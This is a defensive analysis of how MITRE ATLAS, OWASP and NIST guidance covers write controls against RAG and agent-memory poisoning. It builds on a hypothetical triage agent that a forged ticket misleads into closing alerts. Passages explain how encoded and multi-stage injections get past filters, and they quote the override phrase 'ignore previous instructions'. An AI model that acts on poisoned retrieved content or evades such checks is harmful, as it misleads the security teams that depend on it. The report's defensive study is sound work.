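The main defence against RAG Poisoning is a retrieval guardrail, which filters documents after the search finds them and before the model reads them. MITRE ATLAS recommends rejecting content that is untrusted, malicious, irrelevant or unsupported and, for T0071, blocking nested false entries. A check at this point can catch documents that entered the store before the team had any controls, and documents that an intruder inserted directly into the database.

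The poisoned document stays in the store, however, so the guardrail has to catch it every time a search returns it. MITRE lists the stages at which guardrails can work, from input handling to monitoring after deployment, but does not include storage. A team could run the same filter during ingestion, although MITRE doesn't recommend this in the entry.

The guardrail also depends on what the connector records when it writes text to the index, because it can reject an untrusted source only if that source was recorded. If every chunk in the runbook index lists the connector as its author, a guardrail can distinguish the company's own procedures from an outsider's ticket only by their wording.

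MITRE's description of guardrails also includes groundedness checks, which compare the model's answer with trusted material or an approved knowledge base. These checks catch answers the model has invented, but they don't help if the false procedure is in the approved knowledge base, because the answer will match it.

MITRE created the AI Red Team mitigation on 21 July 2026, and its link to RAG Poisoning is the only place where ATLAS names write controls for a retrieval store. It advises testers to put controlled malicious content into representative sources and then improve "source authorization, provenance, content validation, indexing controls, and retrieval-time filtering". The list is nearly complete, but MITRE presents it as work to do after a test and gives no detail on any item. An organisation without a red team could easily skip the entry.

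Planting a runbook to test a live index poisons the index until somebody removes the runbook. MITRE tells testers to plan destructive tests for isolated environments and to remove modified data and persistent instructions afterwards.

### Three controls without a link

Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) calls for a detailed history of each dataset, including its source and a complete record of changes. A runbook index is a dataset that an AI application uses, so the wording covers it. However, the mitigation's five links cover training data, the supply chain, damaged datasets and disguised files, not retrieval stores. MITRE assigns the mitigation to two early phases, understanding the data and preparing it, but a retrieval store keeps taking in documents long after those phases end.

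Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) calls for checking the cryptographic checksum of every AI artifact to detect tampering. This works well for a model file that nobody should change. On stored chunks it would have the same limit as the fingerprints in Agent Memory Guard: it would detect direct edits, but not a forged page that came in through the connector. A link to RAG Poisoning would therefore be justified for an attacker who breaks into the store, but not for one who opens a ticket that the connector then imports.

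Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) comes closest to covering who may write. It advises restricting access to model registries, production models and training data. MITRE ATLAS also links this defence to a technique about malware hidden in AI files, and there it advises restricting write access to model registries and artifact stores. That advice doesn't mention vector databases, although the MITRE ATLAS description of lateral movement (spreading from one system to others) includes them among the targets an intruder may move towards.

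ATLAS applies access control to retrieval stores, but for reading rather than writing. Four mitigations link to the technique of collecting data from a RAG database (T0085.000), and two of them limit what an agent may access so that an attacker who controls it can extract less. Those permissions might also restrict writes if a team configured them that way, but the link descriptions cover only collection.

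*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points to the same imbalance, though it rates ATLAS highly. It credits the spring 2025 release, which added the RAG techniques, with covering the most consequential attacks on the data that agents use. But it describes integrity mitigations such as verifying artifacts, signing code and controlling access to models as directly applicable to gaps in training and the supply chain.

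### What Memory Hardening asks for

Memory Hardening (M0031) is the most complete write control in ATLAS. MITRE rewrote it on 31 July 2026, and it now covers saved preferences, memories of events and facts, conversation summaries, stored chat history and the stores in which agents keep their experience. It asks for four kinds of control:

- **Access:** authenticate memory operations and authorise each one for the right user, tenant, agent and session.
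- **Policy:** limit the size of memory and how often it changes, validate its integrity, and set rules for retention and deletion.
- **Provenance:** record the source of every update, keep a history with known good versions, and quarantine or roll back suspicious records.
- **Monitoring:** audit the reads and writes that matter for security, and look for unusual update rates or an agent that repeatedly updates its own memory.

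OWASP's 2025 LLM list asked only for logs of retrieval, so auditing writes as well as reads adds a missing control. The authorisation rule is also more precise than the least-privilege guideline in ASI06, since it specifies four boundaries that a tester can try to cross.

The scanner note would still get through, because the triage agent has a valid identity, it writes to its own memory within its own session, and one note a day is not an unusual rate. The provenance record would only help trace the note back to the ticket afterwards.

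MITRE ATLAS relies on guardrails to check the content of memories, and states that they don't replace access control, isolation or recovery. However, it doesn't link the guardrails mitigation to memory poisoning or thread poisoning. The Memory technique links to hardening and red teaming, so a team following its links will learn about content filters only if it reads the hardening text to the end.

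Threads have a similar mismatch. Poisoned threads consist of stored chat history, which Memory Hardening covers, but the Thread technique links only to red teaming. A link to Memory Hardening would make sense because MITRE's description says that a thread can extend over multiple sessions, though MITRE may regard a running conversation as too short-lived to need hardening.

The July rewrite also dropped the word "external" and a check on retrieved memories. The earlier text, which appears in PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, a copy from May 2026, called for "external authentication and validation for memory updates" and for semantic integrity checks, which examine the meaning of a retrieved memory before the agent acts on it. The current text keeps authentication and integrity validation.

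Both changes would matter for the scanner note. The May wording required something other than the agent to approve the update, but a reader of the July wording could decide that the agent's own credential is enough. A check before acting would have given the system another chance, three weeks later, to compare the note with the company's asset inventory before closing the alert. The new text does add tenant boundaries, version history and rollback, and it names software that can implement parts of the list, including OWASP's Agent Memory Guard.

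In explaining the link, MITRE adds that hardening should keep saved data from becoming higher-authority instructions, a point that isn't in the list. Anthropic's fix for MemoryTrap, for example, took user memories out of Claude Code's system prompt.

Most of these controls would also work for a runbook index. A connector can authenticate, a store can limit the connector to one tenant's partition, and the team can keep old versions of each page. But MITRE applies the mitigation only to the persistent state of agents, so a team that runs a RAG assistant without an agent has no equivalent entry.

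### What changed after May, and what D3FEND adds

The May copy of ATLAS on PromptRiskDB listed no mitigations for RAG Poisoning, but the 2026.07 file links guardrails and red teaming to it. Compliance tools and vendor mappings that rely on a copy from before July may still report that ATLAS has no defence against RAG poisoning. Memory Hardening has two linked techniques in both versions. The May copy's page named Memory as one of them, and the current file lists Memory and its parent technique, Context Poisoning.

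MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques. It links attacks to defences through digital artifacts, which are things that an attack touches and a defence protects, such as a file or a database record. On 24 August 2026, D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* page reproduced the ATLAS definition of T0070 but listed no artifacts for it, which left no basis for inferring countermeasures.

A defender could start from ATT&CK instead. *Oracle Poisoning* names Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) as the closest match there. That technique suits an intruder who alters records in the database, but it fits poorly when a connector indexes a stranger's email as designed.

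## What do NIST's AI publications say about poisoned retrieval and memory?

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI covers poisoned knowledge bases in RAG systems, and its guide to secure AI development gives detailed advice on preventing tampering with the data used to build models. Neither sets rules for who may write to a retrieval store. Most of the taxonomy's defences act on the model or on text about to reach it. Only the taxonomy mentions agent memory, and only in passing.

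*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) describes attacks and the known defences against them. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) recommends practices to developers. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz et al., 2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, applies NIST's general AI risk framework to generative AI. In 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public about the security of AI agents.

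| Publication | Date | What NIST does in it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2, the taxonomy | March 2025 | Describes | Voluntary, with no legal force |
| AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile | 2024 | Suggests actions | Companion to a voluntary framework |
| SP 800-218A, secure development | July 2024 | Recommends practices | "Not a checklist"; organisations may adapt or omit items |
| Request for information on AI agents | January 2026 | Asks questions | Answers will inform voluntary guidelines |

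All four NIST publications are voluntary, so a company can fail an audit against them only if a contract or regulator makes their advice mandatory.

### Where the taxonomy places a poisoned runbook

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker can control. The most important capability on a write path is "resource control", the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that a model takes in while it is running. If a security team's assistant indexes helpdesk tickets, anyone who can open a ticket has this capability. Resource control is similar to being an effective writer, since neither requires an account on the store.

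Resource control makes indirect prompt injection possible. Under attacks on integrity, Vassilev and colleagues list knowledge base poisoning as one technique for indirect prompt injection, citing two papers. PoisonedRAG poisons a knowledge base so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answers to particular questions. Phantom shows that a single planted document can serve several malicious aims.

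The glossary doesn't match this placement. It defines poisoning attacks as interference with a model during training, and data poisoning as control over part of the training data, so a planted runbook fits neither definition.

NIST's taxonomy puts both a runbook with a hidden instruction to the model and a runbook that only contains a false procedure under indirect prompt injection. OWASP's 2026 list would most naturally separate the two. NIST's glossary definition of prompt injection covers any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a trusted prompt, so it includes a false procedure that gives the model no instruction. But several of the defences NIST lists look for instructions, so they would miss a false procedure.

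These incidents are also awkward to label because knowledge base poisoning has no NIST identifier of its own. A team that wants a NIST label should probably use NISTAML.015 (indirect prompt injection) and name the technique in words, because NISTAML.013 (data poisoning) would group the incident with attacks on training.

NIST's record page for Vassilev and colleagues still lists the March 2025 edition. NIST added a note there in June 2025 about an error on page x of the report, where the index of attack identifiers begins. The note doesn't include the correction, so it's sensible to check an identifier against the chapter before relying on it.

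### Techniques that defeat checks on stored text

Vassilev and colleagues describe several ways to get an injection past a defender, and some of them would also work against checks before storage.

Neural Exec uses optimisation to generate phrases that make a model follow an injected instruction. These phrases can survive a RAG pipeline that splits documents into chunks and filters them by context, so a team can't rely on those steps to disrupt an attack.

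Attackers can also encode an instruction and tell the model to decode it. Base64, for example, turns text into a string of letters and digits. A filter that searches for "ignore previous instructions" won't find the phrase in that string, but it could still flag the string itself, which would look odd in a runbook.

Multi-stage injections are harder to catch at ingestion because the stored document only directs the model to another resource, such as a web page, that contains the harmful instructions. As with remote content that a connector fetches, the attacker can change the page after a reviewer has checked the document. Stopping the assistant from opening links in retrieved text would block this route, but it would also limit assistants that need to browse.

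A planted document can also make a system stop working. One demonstrated attack injects a prompt that forbids the model to use a certain API, such as search. Another instructs the model to replace characters in retrieved text with lookalikes. If the security team's assistant did this to a machine's name, a later lookup would not find the machine. An analyst might well report a fault in the inventory without suspecting the runbook index.

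Some injections spread from one user to others. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that makes an email assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. If the recipients' assistants also index incoming mail, they write those messages to other stores.

### What the taxonomy recommends and where it sees limits

The taxonomy lists three kinds of defence against indirect prompt injection:

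- Developers can train the model to resist it, for instance by fine-tuning it for a single task or teaching it which sources of instructions to trust more.
- Software, often based on another language model, can try to detect injections.
- The application can process the input. It might remove instructions from third-party data, mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, or tell the model to disregard instructions in that text.

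A team could remove instructions during ingestion as well as at query time, so that defence can also serve as a content check before storage. The list doesn't cover authorising writers, recording changes or rolling them back. None of the three listed defences would reliably stop the ticket about the approved scanner, which contains no instruction.

Vassilev and colleagues also warn that detectors based on language models can be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. The same warning applies to the agents that OWASP recommends for validating memories.

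Because no current defence gives full protection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that injections will succeed. They mention using several language models with different permissions, and letting models reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. In the triage agent, that could work as follows:

1. One model reads the ticket. It has no permission to write to memory or close alerts.
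2. It fills in a fixed form with the ticket number, the machine's name and the status that the sender claims for it.
3. A second model, which can write to memory, receives the form but not the ticket.

A hidden instruction in the ticket is unlikely to reach the second model if the software rejects anything that doesn't fit the form. The false claim still gets through, because "approved scanner" is a valid entry for the claimed status. But the form makes the claim easy to compare with the asset inventory and keeps the ticket number attached.

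In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues say that the evidence for many defences is weak. Researchers use different assumptions and methods, so their results are often impossible to compare. New defences often look very strong and then fail against attacks that their designers didn't foresee. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own defences, but acknowledge that this is difficult and slow.

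The taxonomy also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance at all of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model open to attack. An attacker who can plant only one short passage has less room to find such a prompt than one who types directly into the chat. The result is still a reason to use controls that don't depend on the model, such as write permissions, though the taxonomy doesn't draw that conclusion for retrieval stores.

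Its closest advice on write integrity concerns training data. Large datasets often consist of links, and an attacker can buy some of the linked domains and replace the content. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the provider publish cryptographic hashes so that downloaders can check the data. A connector that indexes outside web pages runs the same risk, but a hash check suits only sources that don't change, such as a fixed edition of a vendor manual, and would fail every time a daily threat feed was updated.

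### Agents and memory in the taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues note that agents may have memory but say nothing more about it. Their account of agent hijacking covers untrusted text in the agent's current context, but not text that the agent saves and reads back later.

The taxonomy's division between attacks on training and attacks on deployed systems doesn't help either. Memory poisoning happens after deployment, but its effect lasts, as it does with poisoned training data. In NIST's terms, the scanner note is an integrity violation by indirect prompt injection. NIST has no term for the note's persistence, but MITRE ATLAS has a technique that covers it.

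The report's age explains part of the gap. In March 2025, it described security research on agents as "still in its early stages", and much of the work on memory came later. The one benchmark it lists for prompt injection against agents, AgentDojo, measures whether data from external tools can hijack an agent into carrying out malicious tasks. The scanner note makes the agent do its normal job on a false premise, without giving it a new task.

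### Do the secure development practices reach a live store?

SP 800-218A adds AI-specific advice to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. Booth and colleagues give each task a priority and attach recommendations, considerations and notes. A recommendation is something an organisation should do, and a consideration is something it should think about doing.

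Several tasks would protect a runbook index well if they applied to it:

| Task | What it covers | Priority | What it would do for a runbook index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.2 | Protecting data from unauthorised access and modification, with continuous monitoring of its integrity | High | Limit who can write and expose tampering |
| PW.3.1 | Analysing data for poisoning and tampering before use, and verifying its provenance and integrity | High | Check documents before storage |
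| PW.3.2 | Tracking provenance and documenting data of unknown origin | Medium | Show which documents nobody can vouch for |

NIST wrote all three tasks for AI, and none was in the general framework. But each applies only to "training, testing, fine-tuning, and aligning data", which doesn't include a runbook in a retrieval store. Booth and colleagues would want a security team to check every runbook for poisoning before fine-tuning a model on them, but the three tasks don't apply if the team puts the same runbooks into an index.

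Booth and colleagues' scope statement excludes live stores more directly. It covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or operating AI systems. Building the RAG assistant is therefore in scope, but the connector's nightly imports are not. Most of data governance is also out of scope, which leaves write permissions on a live index to NIST's general controls, such as those in SP 800-53.

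Some of the advice does reach the write path, because developers decide during development how the finished system will behave.

- **Connector settings (PS.1.1).** Only authorised people, tools and services should have access to code, including configuration that a team keeps as code. If the connector's settings are stored this way, the task limits who can add a new source to the index.
- **Inputs (PW.5.1).** Booth and colleagues recommend logging, analysing and validating all inputs to the model, and cleaning or dropping those with problems. A retrieved passage is an input, so a validator would get a chance to reject it when somebody asks a question.
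- **New sources (PW.8.2).** They recommend retesting a model when somebody retrains it or adds new data sources. Read broadly, this would call for a test when the team connects a public threat feed. A bad page in a wiki that the team already indexes wouldn't trigger one.

The recommendation to log full inputs also improves on the retrieval logs in LLM08:2025. An input log preserves the passage as the model received it, so an investigator can compare it with the current version. The log still doesn't identify the account that changed the passage.

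Booth and colleagues suggest checking that a model isn't "in a critical path to make significant security decisions" without a human involved. This applies almost directly to the triage agent, since closing an alert can be such a decision. An analyst who had to confirm each closure would at least see the scanner note, but might confirm without looking further when the reason given is "approved scanner."

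The advice on recovery does not explicitly cover the retrieval store either. It says organisations should have criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version "and its components". Elsewhere, the examples of acquired AI components include training datasets, reward models and configuration parameters. A team could count its retrieval index as a component and keep old versions of it, but a team that reads the list literally would restore the model and leave the poisoned index in place.

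Booth and colleagues treat provenance more practically than some research definitions do. They accept that it is sometimes unknown and ask organisations to document where that is the case, whereas Lin and colleagues count a whole memory as unauthorised if a single entry has no known source. For a helpdesk mailbox, only documenting unknown sources is workable, and the system could use the record of unknown senders to decide which entries to keep away from approved procedures.

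NIST describes stronger protection for model weights than for data. Its examples include digital signatures and multi-party authorisation, which requires more than one person to approve an action. Multi-party authorisation would also suit a runbook that tells analysts to run destructive commands, because an attacker could no longer change it with a single stolen account.

Booth and colleagues link their tasks to version 1.1 of OWASP's LLM list, from 2023, so some of the reference numbers are out of date. For example, PW.3.1 cites LLM03, which was training data poisoning in that version but is now Excessive Agency.

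### The Generative AI Profile and content provenance

NIST drew on a public working group for the Generative AI Profile. According to NIST, the group limited its work to governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The security of stored data was not one of these areas, though content provenance is closely related.

For someone defending a retrieval store, content provenance means who wrote a runbook and how it reached the index. In discussions of generative AI, the term often refers instead to tracing what a model has produced. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe watermarks, hidden signals in generated content, as a way to trace its provenance and distinguish it from human work.

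If the assistant's incident summaries carried a watermark, a connector could recognise them in the ticket system and keep them out of the index of human-written documents. The taxonomy states that no watermark is robust in all circumstances, and rewriting or translating a summary could weaken it. For text from the company's own assistant, it is simpler to have the software attach a label when it saves the ticket. A watermark would help more with text that staff have pasted in from elsewhere, but only if the model that wrote it added one that the connector can read.

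The other areas apply to stores less directly. Testing before deployment can find a weak connector but not a poisoned document that arrives six months later. Disclosure could improve the public record, which probably misses many attacks on companies' internal stores.

### NIST's 2026 work on agents

According to CIO Dive, CAISI develops methods for assessing AI security, tests models for weaknesses and works with industry on voluntary standards. In January 2026, it published a request for information about AI agents that lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks of interest (Federal Register, 2026). The request also mentions "memory management", but in the ordinary software sense of how a program uses a computer's memory, and treats it as a risk that agents share with other software. It concentrates on risks that come from the model.

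The request covers agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", as MeriTalk quotes it. The triage agent qualifies because it closes alerts in another system, and its memory is relevant as a possible cause of such a change. The request would not cover an agent that stored false information but only repeated it in its replies.

That boundary also excludes the security team's first assistant, which only answers questions from runbooks. CAISI said it wasn't seeking input on RAG systems that don't act autonomously, unless the input bears directly on the security of agents. Yet an engineer who follows a forged runbook can do as much damage as an agent that follows one.

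MeriTalk reports that the questions in NIST's request for comments covered least privilege and rollback. Either could apply to memory if respondents chose to discuss it. NIST (2026) also asked how to constrain and monitor an agent's access to the environment it runs in. The request recommends no controls, but NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and best practices. Comments closed on 9 March 2026.

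A 2025 NIST draft describes the agency's own prototype RAG chatbot, including the technical decisions behind it, the limitations staff observed and the safeguards they chose. It could give other teams ideas, but NIST states that the draft is not implementation guidance.

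## Can NIST's security controls be applied to retrieval stores and memory?

NIST's security controls can be applied to a runbook index, but only partly to an agent's memory. NIST's general control catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, has safeguards for all six write controls, but an organisation must decide that the contents of its index fall under them. The safeguards fit poorly when an agent writes its own memory, because the agent has permission to write, the entry is free text, and an integrity check protects whatever the agent saved. NIST plans adapted versions of the catalogue for AI, but by late 2026 it had published only an outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), which doesn't cover RAG or agents.

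### Whom the catalogue binds

NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers any kind of computing platform, from cloud services to industrial control systems. NIST develops it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which makes NIST responsible for minimum security requirements for US federal information systems, so federal agencies have to apply it. It applies to national security systems only if the officials in charge of them approve, and everyone else may use it voluntarily.

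A company can still become subject to these controls through its customers. The *Access Restrictions for Change* page on the compliance tool myctrl.tools lists one of them under TX-RAMP, a Texas programme that certifies cloud services for state agencies. A vendor that sells a hosted RAG assistant to such an agency may have to meet that control.

NIST's newer AI documents don't have this force. NIST describes the planned AI versions of the catalogue as suggestions that organisations may use as much or as little as they like. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) note in their draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that federal agencies may use unfinished guidance, but that existing requirements stay in force until NIST completes it. An agency that runs a RAG assistant today must therefore still follow the general catalogue.

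Each agency applies only some of the controls. It rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a breach could cause, and starts from the matching baseline, a set of controls listed in the companion publication SP 800-53B. It then adds, removes or adjusts controls.

### How NIST writes a control

CM-5, one of the shortest controls, covers who may change a system. The table lists its parts, using the copies of NIST's text on myctrl.tools and in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*.

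| Part | Content in CM-5 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and name | CM-5, Access Restrictions for Change | "CM" stands for the configuration management family |
| Baselines | Low, moderate and high | Shows which systems need the control by default |
| Control statement | The organisation must define, document, approve and enforce limits on who can reach the system, in person or electronically, to change it | States what the organisation must do |
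| Discussion | Only qualified and authorised people should be able to start a change | Explains the requirement |
| Related controls | AC-3, AC-6, SI-10 and seven others | Points to controls that support this one |

An assessor can check each of the four verbs in the statement. For the runbook index, the team would define who may change it, write the rule down, have someone with authority approve it, and configure the database to block changes from everyone else. An assessor could read the rule, look for the approval and try to insert a runbook from an account that shouldn't have write access. NIST publishes its assessment procedures separately in SP 800-53A, which it updated together with the catalogue in August 2025 (NIST, 2025).

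Many controls also have blanks, called organisation-defined parameters. NIST requires vulnerability scans in RA-5, for example, but leaves their frequency to the organisation, so two organisations can comply with the same control and have very different protection. Some controls have enhancements, which are optional additions numbered in brackets, such as SI-10(5).

CM-5 has no blank for an organization to fill in, but it leaves a similar choice about what counts as a change to the "system". In the discussion, NIST refers to changes in hardware, software, firmware and the operational procedures related to the system. On an ordinary reading, a new page in an index is none of these, because adding a record to a database normally counts as using the system rather than changing it. But in a RAG assistant, a new runbook can change the advice analysts receive as much as a software update would.

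The team can settle this by listing the runbook index as an item under change control. Otherwise, an assessor could reasonably mark CM-5 as satisfied even though anyone in the company can edit the wiki that feeds the index.

### The six write controls in SP 800-53

The table lists the closest counterparts to each write control. The last column shows whether each counterpart is in the moderate baseline, which NIST uses as the starting point for its AI work.

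| Write control | Closest controls in SP 800-53 | What they require | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer authorisation | AC-3 Access Enforcement, AC-6 Least Privilege, CM-5 | The system enforces approved permissions, and each account has only the access its task needs | Yes |
| Source authentication and provenance | AU-10 Non-repudiation, SR-4 Provenance, SI-10(5) on trusted sources | Strong evidence of who did something, a record of where data came from, and limits on accepted sources | No |
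| Content checks before storage | SI-10 Information Input Validation | The system checks that the inputs an organisation names are valid | Yes |
| Separation | AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement | Information moves only along approved routes | Yes |
| Tamper protection and logging | SI-7 on information integrity, AU-2 Event Logging, AU-9 on protecting audit records | Tools detect unauthorised changes, and logs record chosen events and resist alteration | Yes |
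| Expiry, versioning and rollback | CM-3 Configuration Change Control, CP-9 System Backup, CP-10 on recovery | Someone reviews and records changes, and the system can return to a known state | Yes, except that expiry has no close match |

Most of these controls suit a runbook index well. Under AC-3 and AC-6, the connector that imports tickets could add entries to the ticket index but have no rights on the runbook index. Under CM-3, a runbook that contains a destructive command could require a reviewer's approval before it goes live. Runbooks rarely change, so under SI-7 the team can keep a fingerprint of each approved version and detect any version that doesn't match.

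AC-4 is probably the most useful control for effective writers because it governs where information may go. A stranger who emails the helpdesk has no account on the store, so there is no permission to remove. But a rule that bars text in the helpdesk inbox from the runbook index applies to the stranger's text, whichever account is used to add it.

The protection SI-10 and AU-2 provide depends on what the organisation specifies in them. A team could choose to validate only file type and length, and a forged runbook that met both requirements would pass. The team could also log every search but no insertions, which would repeat the gap in OWASP's 2025 entry on retrieval stores.

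Provenance is the weakest row in the table. AU-10 is only in the high baseline, and SR-4 and SI-10(5) are in no baseline, so an agency can apply the whole moderate baseline without recording who originally wrote each chunk. The moderate baseline's audit controls do require log records that identify the account behind an event, but for an ingested wiki page that account is the connector's rather than the page author's.

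The controls also barely cover expiry. SI-12 covers how long an organisation keeps information, mainly to comply with laws and policies on records. It wouldn't make a claim expire if nobody had confirmed it.

### When the agent is the writer

Suppose the security team applies all of these controls to the triage agent's memory, and the agent then reads the ticket about the approved scanner. The controls would probably work as follows:

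- **AC-3 and AC-6.** The agent may write to its own memory, and saving notes is part of its job. The write is authorised and the permission is no wider than necessary.
- **SI-10.** The note is one ordinary sentence of normal length and contains no code, so it passes validation.
- **AU-2 and AU-10.** The log correctly shows that the agent wrote the note. This helps an investigator later but stops nothing.
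- **SI-7.** The system computes a fingerprint after the save. Three weeks later the note still matches it.
- **CP-9.** The nightly backup copies the note along with everything else.

NIST's authorisation controls rest on the idea that whoever has permission to write is responsible for what they write. This usually holds for an employee who edits a runbook. An agent with permission to write may be repeating a stranger's words, and stricter checks on the agent's identity don't prevent this.

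Input validation works best on values with a known format, such as dates or machine names. If the agent filled in a fixed form instead of writing sentences, as in the design that separates reading tickets from writing memory, then under SI-10 the store could accept an entry only if the asset inventory lists the machine as a scanner. But the agent could no longer keep useful notes that don't fit the form.

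The integrity check could make a false note look more reliable to an investigator, even though a matching fingerprint shows only that the note hasn't changed since the agent saved it. An agent that regularly merges and rewrites its notes also needs a way to renew the fingerprints, so anyone who can steer its writes gets valid fingerprints too.

AC-4 could in principle do better, because the team could use it to forbid any flow of text from outside tickets into the memories that the agent uses to close alerts. The system would have to know which notes contain such text, but that is hard to tell because a language model mixes everything in its context. A cautious rule would label as outside text any note the agent wrote with a ticket in its context. A triage agent reads tickets all day, so nearly every note would get that label unless the team ran a separate session for each ticket.

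A team can also use CM-3 by treating some memories as configuration changes that a person must approve. Suppose the agent saves 200 notes a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Reviewing them all would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If only ten of the notes concern which alerts to ignore, reviewing those would take ten minutes. The scanner note would be among them if the software sorts notes by subject correctly.

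NIST also links CM-5 to AC-5, the separation-of-duties control, which keeps one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process. The triage agent both writes the note and relies on it to close the alert. To apply AC-5, the team could stop the agent from closing an alert based on a note that nobody else has confirmed.

### Which control overlays has NIST published?

NIST began its project on Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to adapt SP 800-53 to AI. Besides selecting controls, an overlay can adjust their wording, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance. NIST (2026) plans five reports:

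- **NISTIR 8605** explains the method.
- **NISTIR 8605A** covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI.
- **NISTIR 8605B** covers adapting and using generative AI, the natural home for the runbook assistant.
- **NISTIR 8605C** covers controls for AI developers.
- **NISTIR 8605D** covers single-agent and multi-agent systems, which would include the triage agent.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision. Its list of traits includes planning, adapting and carrying out tasks, but not remembering between sessions. For multi-agent systems it adds coordination but doesn't mention shared memory. These are only short descriptions of scope, so the agent report could still cover memory.

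The schedule has slipped. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it moved the drafts of the first two reports to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026). It expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still has nothing newer than the January outline.

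That update also changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hasn't altered documents it had already issued, so it helps to search for the overlays under both names.

### What the January outline would do for stored data

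The outline has 11 worked examples of adapted controls and a list of 48 more that NIST may include. None of the worked examples concerns a retrieval store or agent memory, but some of the advice applies to them.

NIST's example for AC-6 extends least privilege to AI agents and services. It suggests unique, non-shared identities for training pipelines and other components, and service accounts that can access only specific datasets. Applied to a runbook index, this would mean a separate account for each connector. The store could then at least distinguish helpdesk mail from wiki pages, which it can't do if one account imports everything. NIST's stated purpose for the control is to keep the model available only to authorised people, so a team would have to extend the advice to writes on its own.

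Under SI-3(8), which covers detecting unauthorised commands, NIST wants software that takes in data to check it for system commands, much as existing tools check for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. This is the closest the outline comes to checking content before it is stored. Database commands follow a strict grammar, so they are easier to recognise than instructions to a language model, which can be any sentence.

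The list of further candidates is more relevant. It includes AC-3, AU-2, CM-3, CM-5, SI-7 and SI-10, and would add SR-4 and SI-10(5), two of the provenance controls that the moderate baseline lacks. NIST assumes that organisations already have that baseline, which explains why the list omits AC-4 and the backup controls. AU-10 is in neither the list nor the baseline.

The enhancement SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. It is hard to apply to one of the outline's two use cases, in which a company uses predictive AI to screen applicants' résumés and updates the model after interviews and hires. An employer can require a format but would struggle to accept résumés only from trusted sources, because applicants are strangers. OWASP's trusted-source rule has the same problem. The model updates resemble an agent's memory, since each past outcome affects later decisions.

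NIST's method could limit its later reports on generative AI and agents, because it starts from the attacks in NIST's taxonomy, maps them to controls and then adapts those controls. The 11 examples for predictive AI reasonably omit the taxonomy's identifier for indirect prompt injection, the class that includes poisoned knowledge bases, but the generative AI report will need to link that identifier to controls. The taxonomy also has no term for the persistence of a poisoned memory, so NIST would have to look beyond it for the agent report.

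### What the Cyber AI Profile adds

The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, to AI. For each outcome, Megas and colleagues suggest a priority from 1 (highest) to 3, add advice specific to AI and name related SP 800-53 controls. They do this for three areas: securing AI systems (Secure), using AI for defence (Defend) and resisting attacks that use AI (Thwart).

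NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May and was still reviewing comments, according to the project's renamed page, *Cyber SI Profile*. A preliminary draft comes before the first full public draft, so the wording and priorities may change.

These are the outcomes closest to the write path, with their priorities for securing AI systems:

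| Outcome | Priority | Advice from Megas and colleagues | Open question for an index or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.DS-10, data in use | 1 | Semantic search makes it harder to control what a system shares | Who may write the data? |
| PR.DS-01, data at rest | 1 | Ordinary measures such as encryption and backups still apply | What if an authorised account stores something false? |
| ID.AM-07, data inventories | 1 | Maintain provenance, and treat modified data as a possible sign of poisoning | Does this include live documents as well as training data? |
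| PR.AA-05, permissions | 1 | Give AI agents only the permissions their role requires | Which memories may an agent write? |
| DE.CM-09, monitoring | 1 | Track what AI systems do, since they can create and change data themselves | How can a monitor recognise a bad write? |
| PR.DS-11, backups | 2 | Keep tested backups of models, clean training data and configuration files | Are the index and memory included? |

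PR.DS-10 is the only one of these outcomes defined by the integrity of data in use, but the advice under it is mostly about leaks. Megas and colleagues note that a developer can tightly control what a service returns from an SQL database, but that this is harder when the service searches by meaning. The same difficulty affects integrity, because a team can't easily predict which questions will bring up a planted document. Megas and colleagues mention "integrity poisoning" as a concern but don't explain how to prevent it while data is in use.

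DE.CM-09 comes closest to covering an agent that writes its own memory. Megas and colleagues call for new monitoring because AI can create and alter data without human involvement. For the triage agent, this would justify logging each memory write with the ticket that prompted it. They also ask organisations to give AI systems their own identities so they can trace each system's actions.

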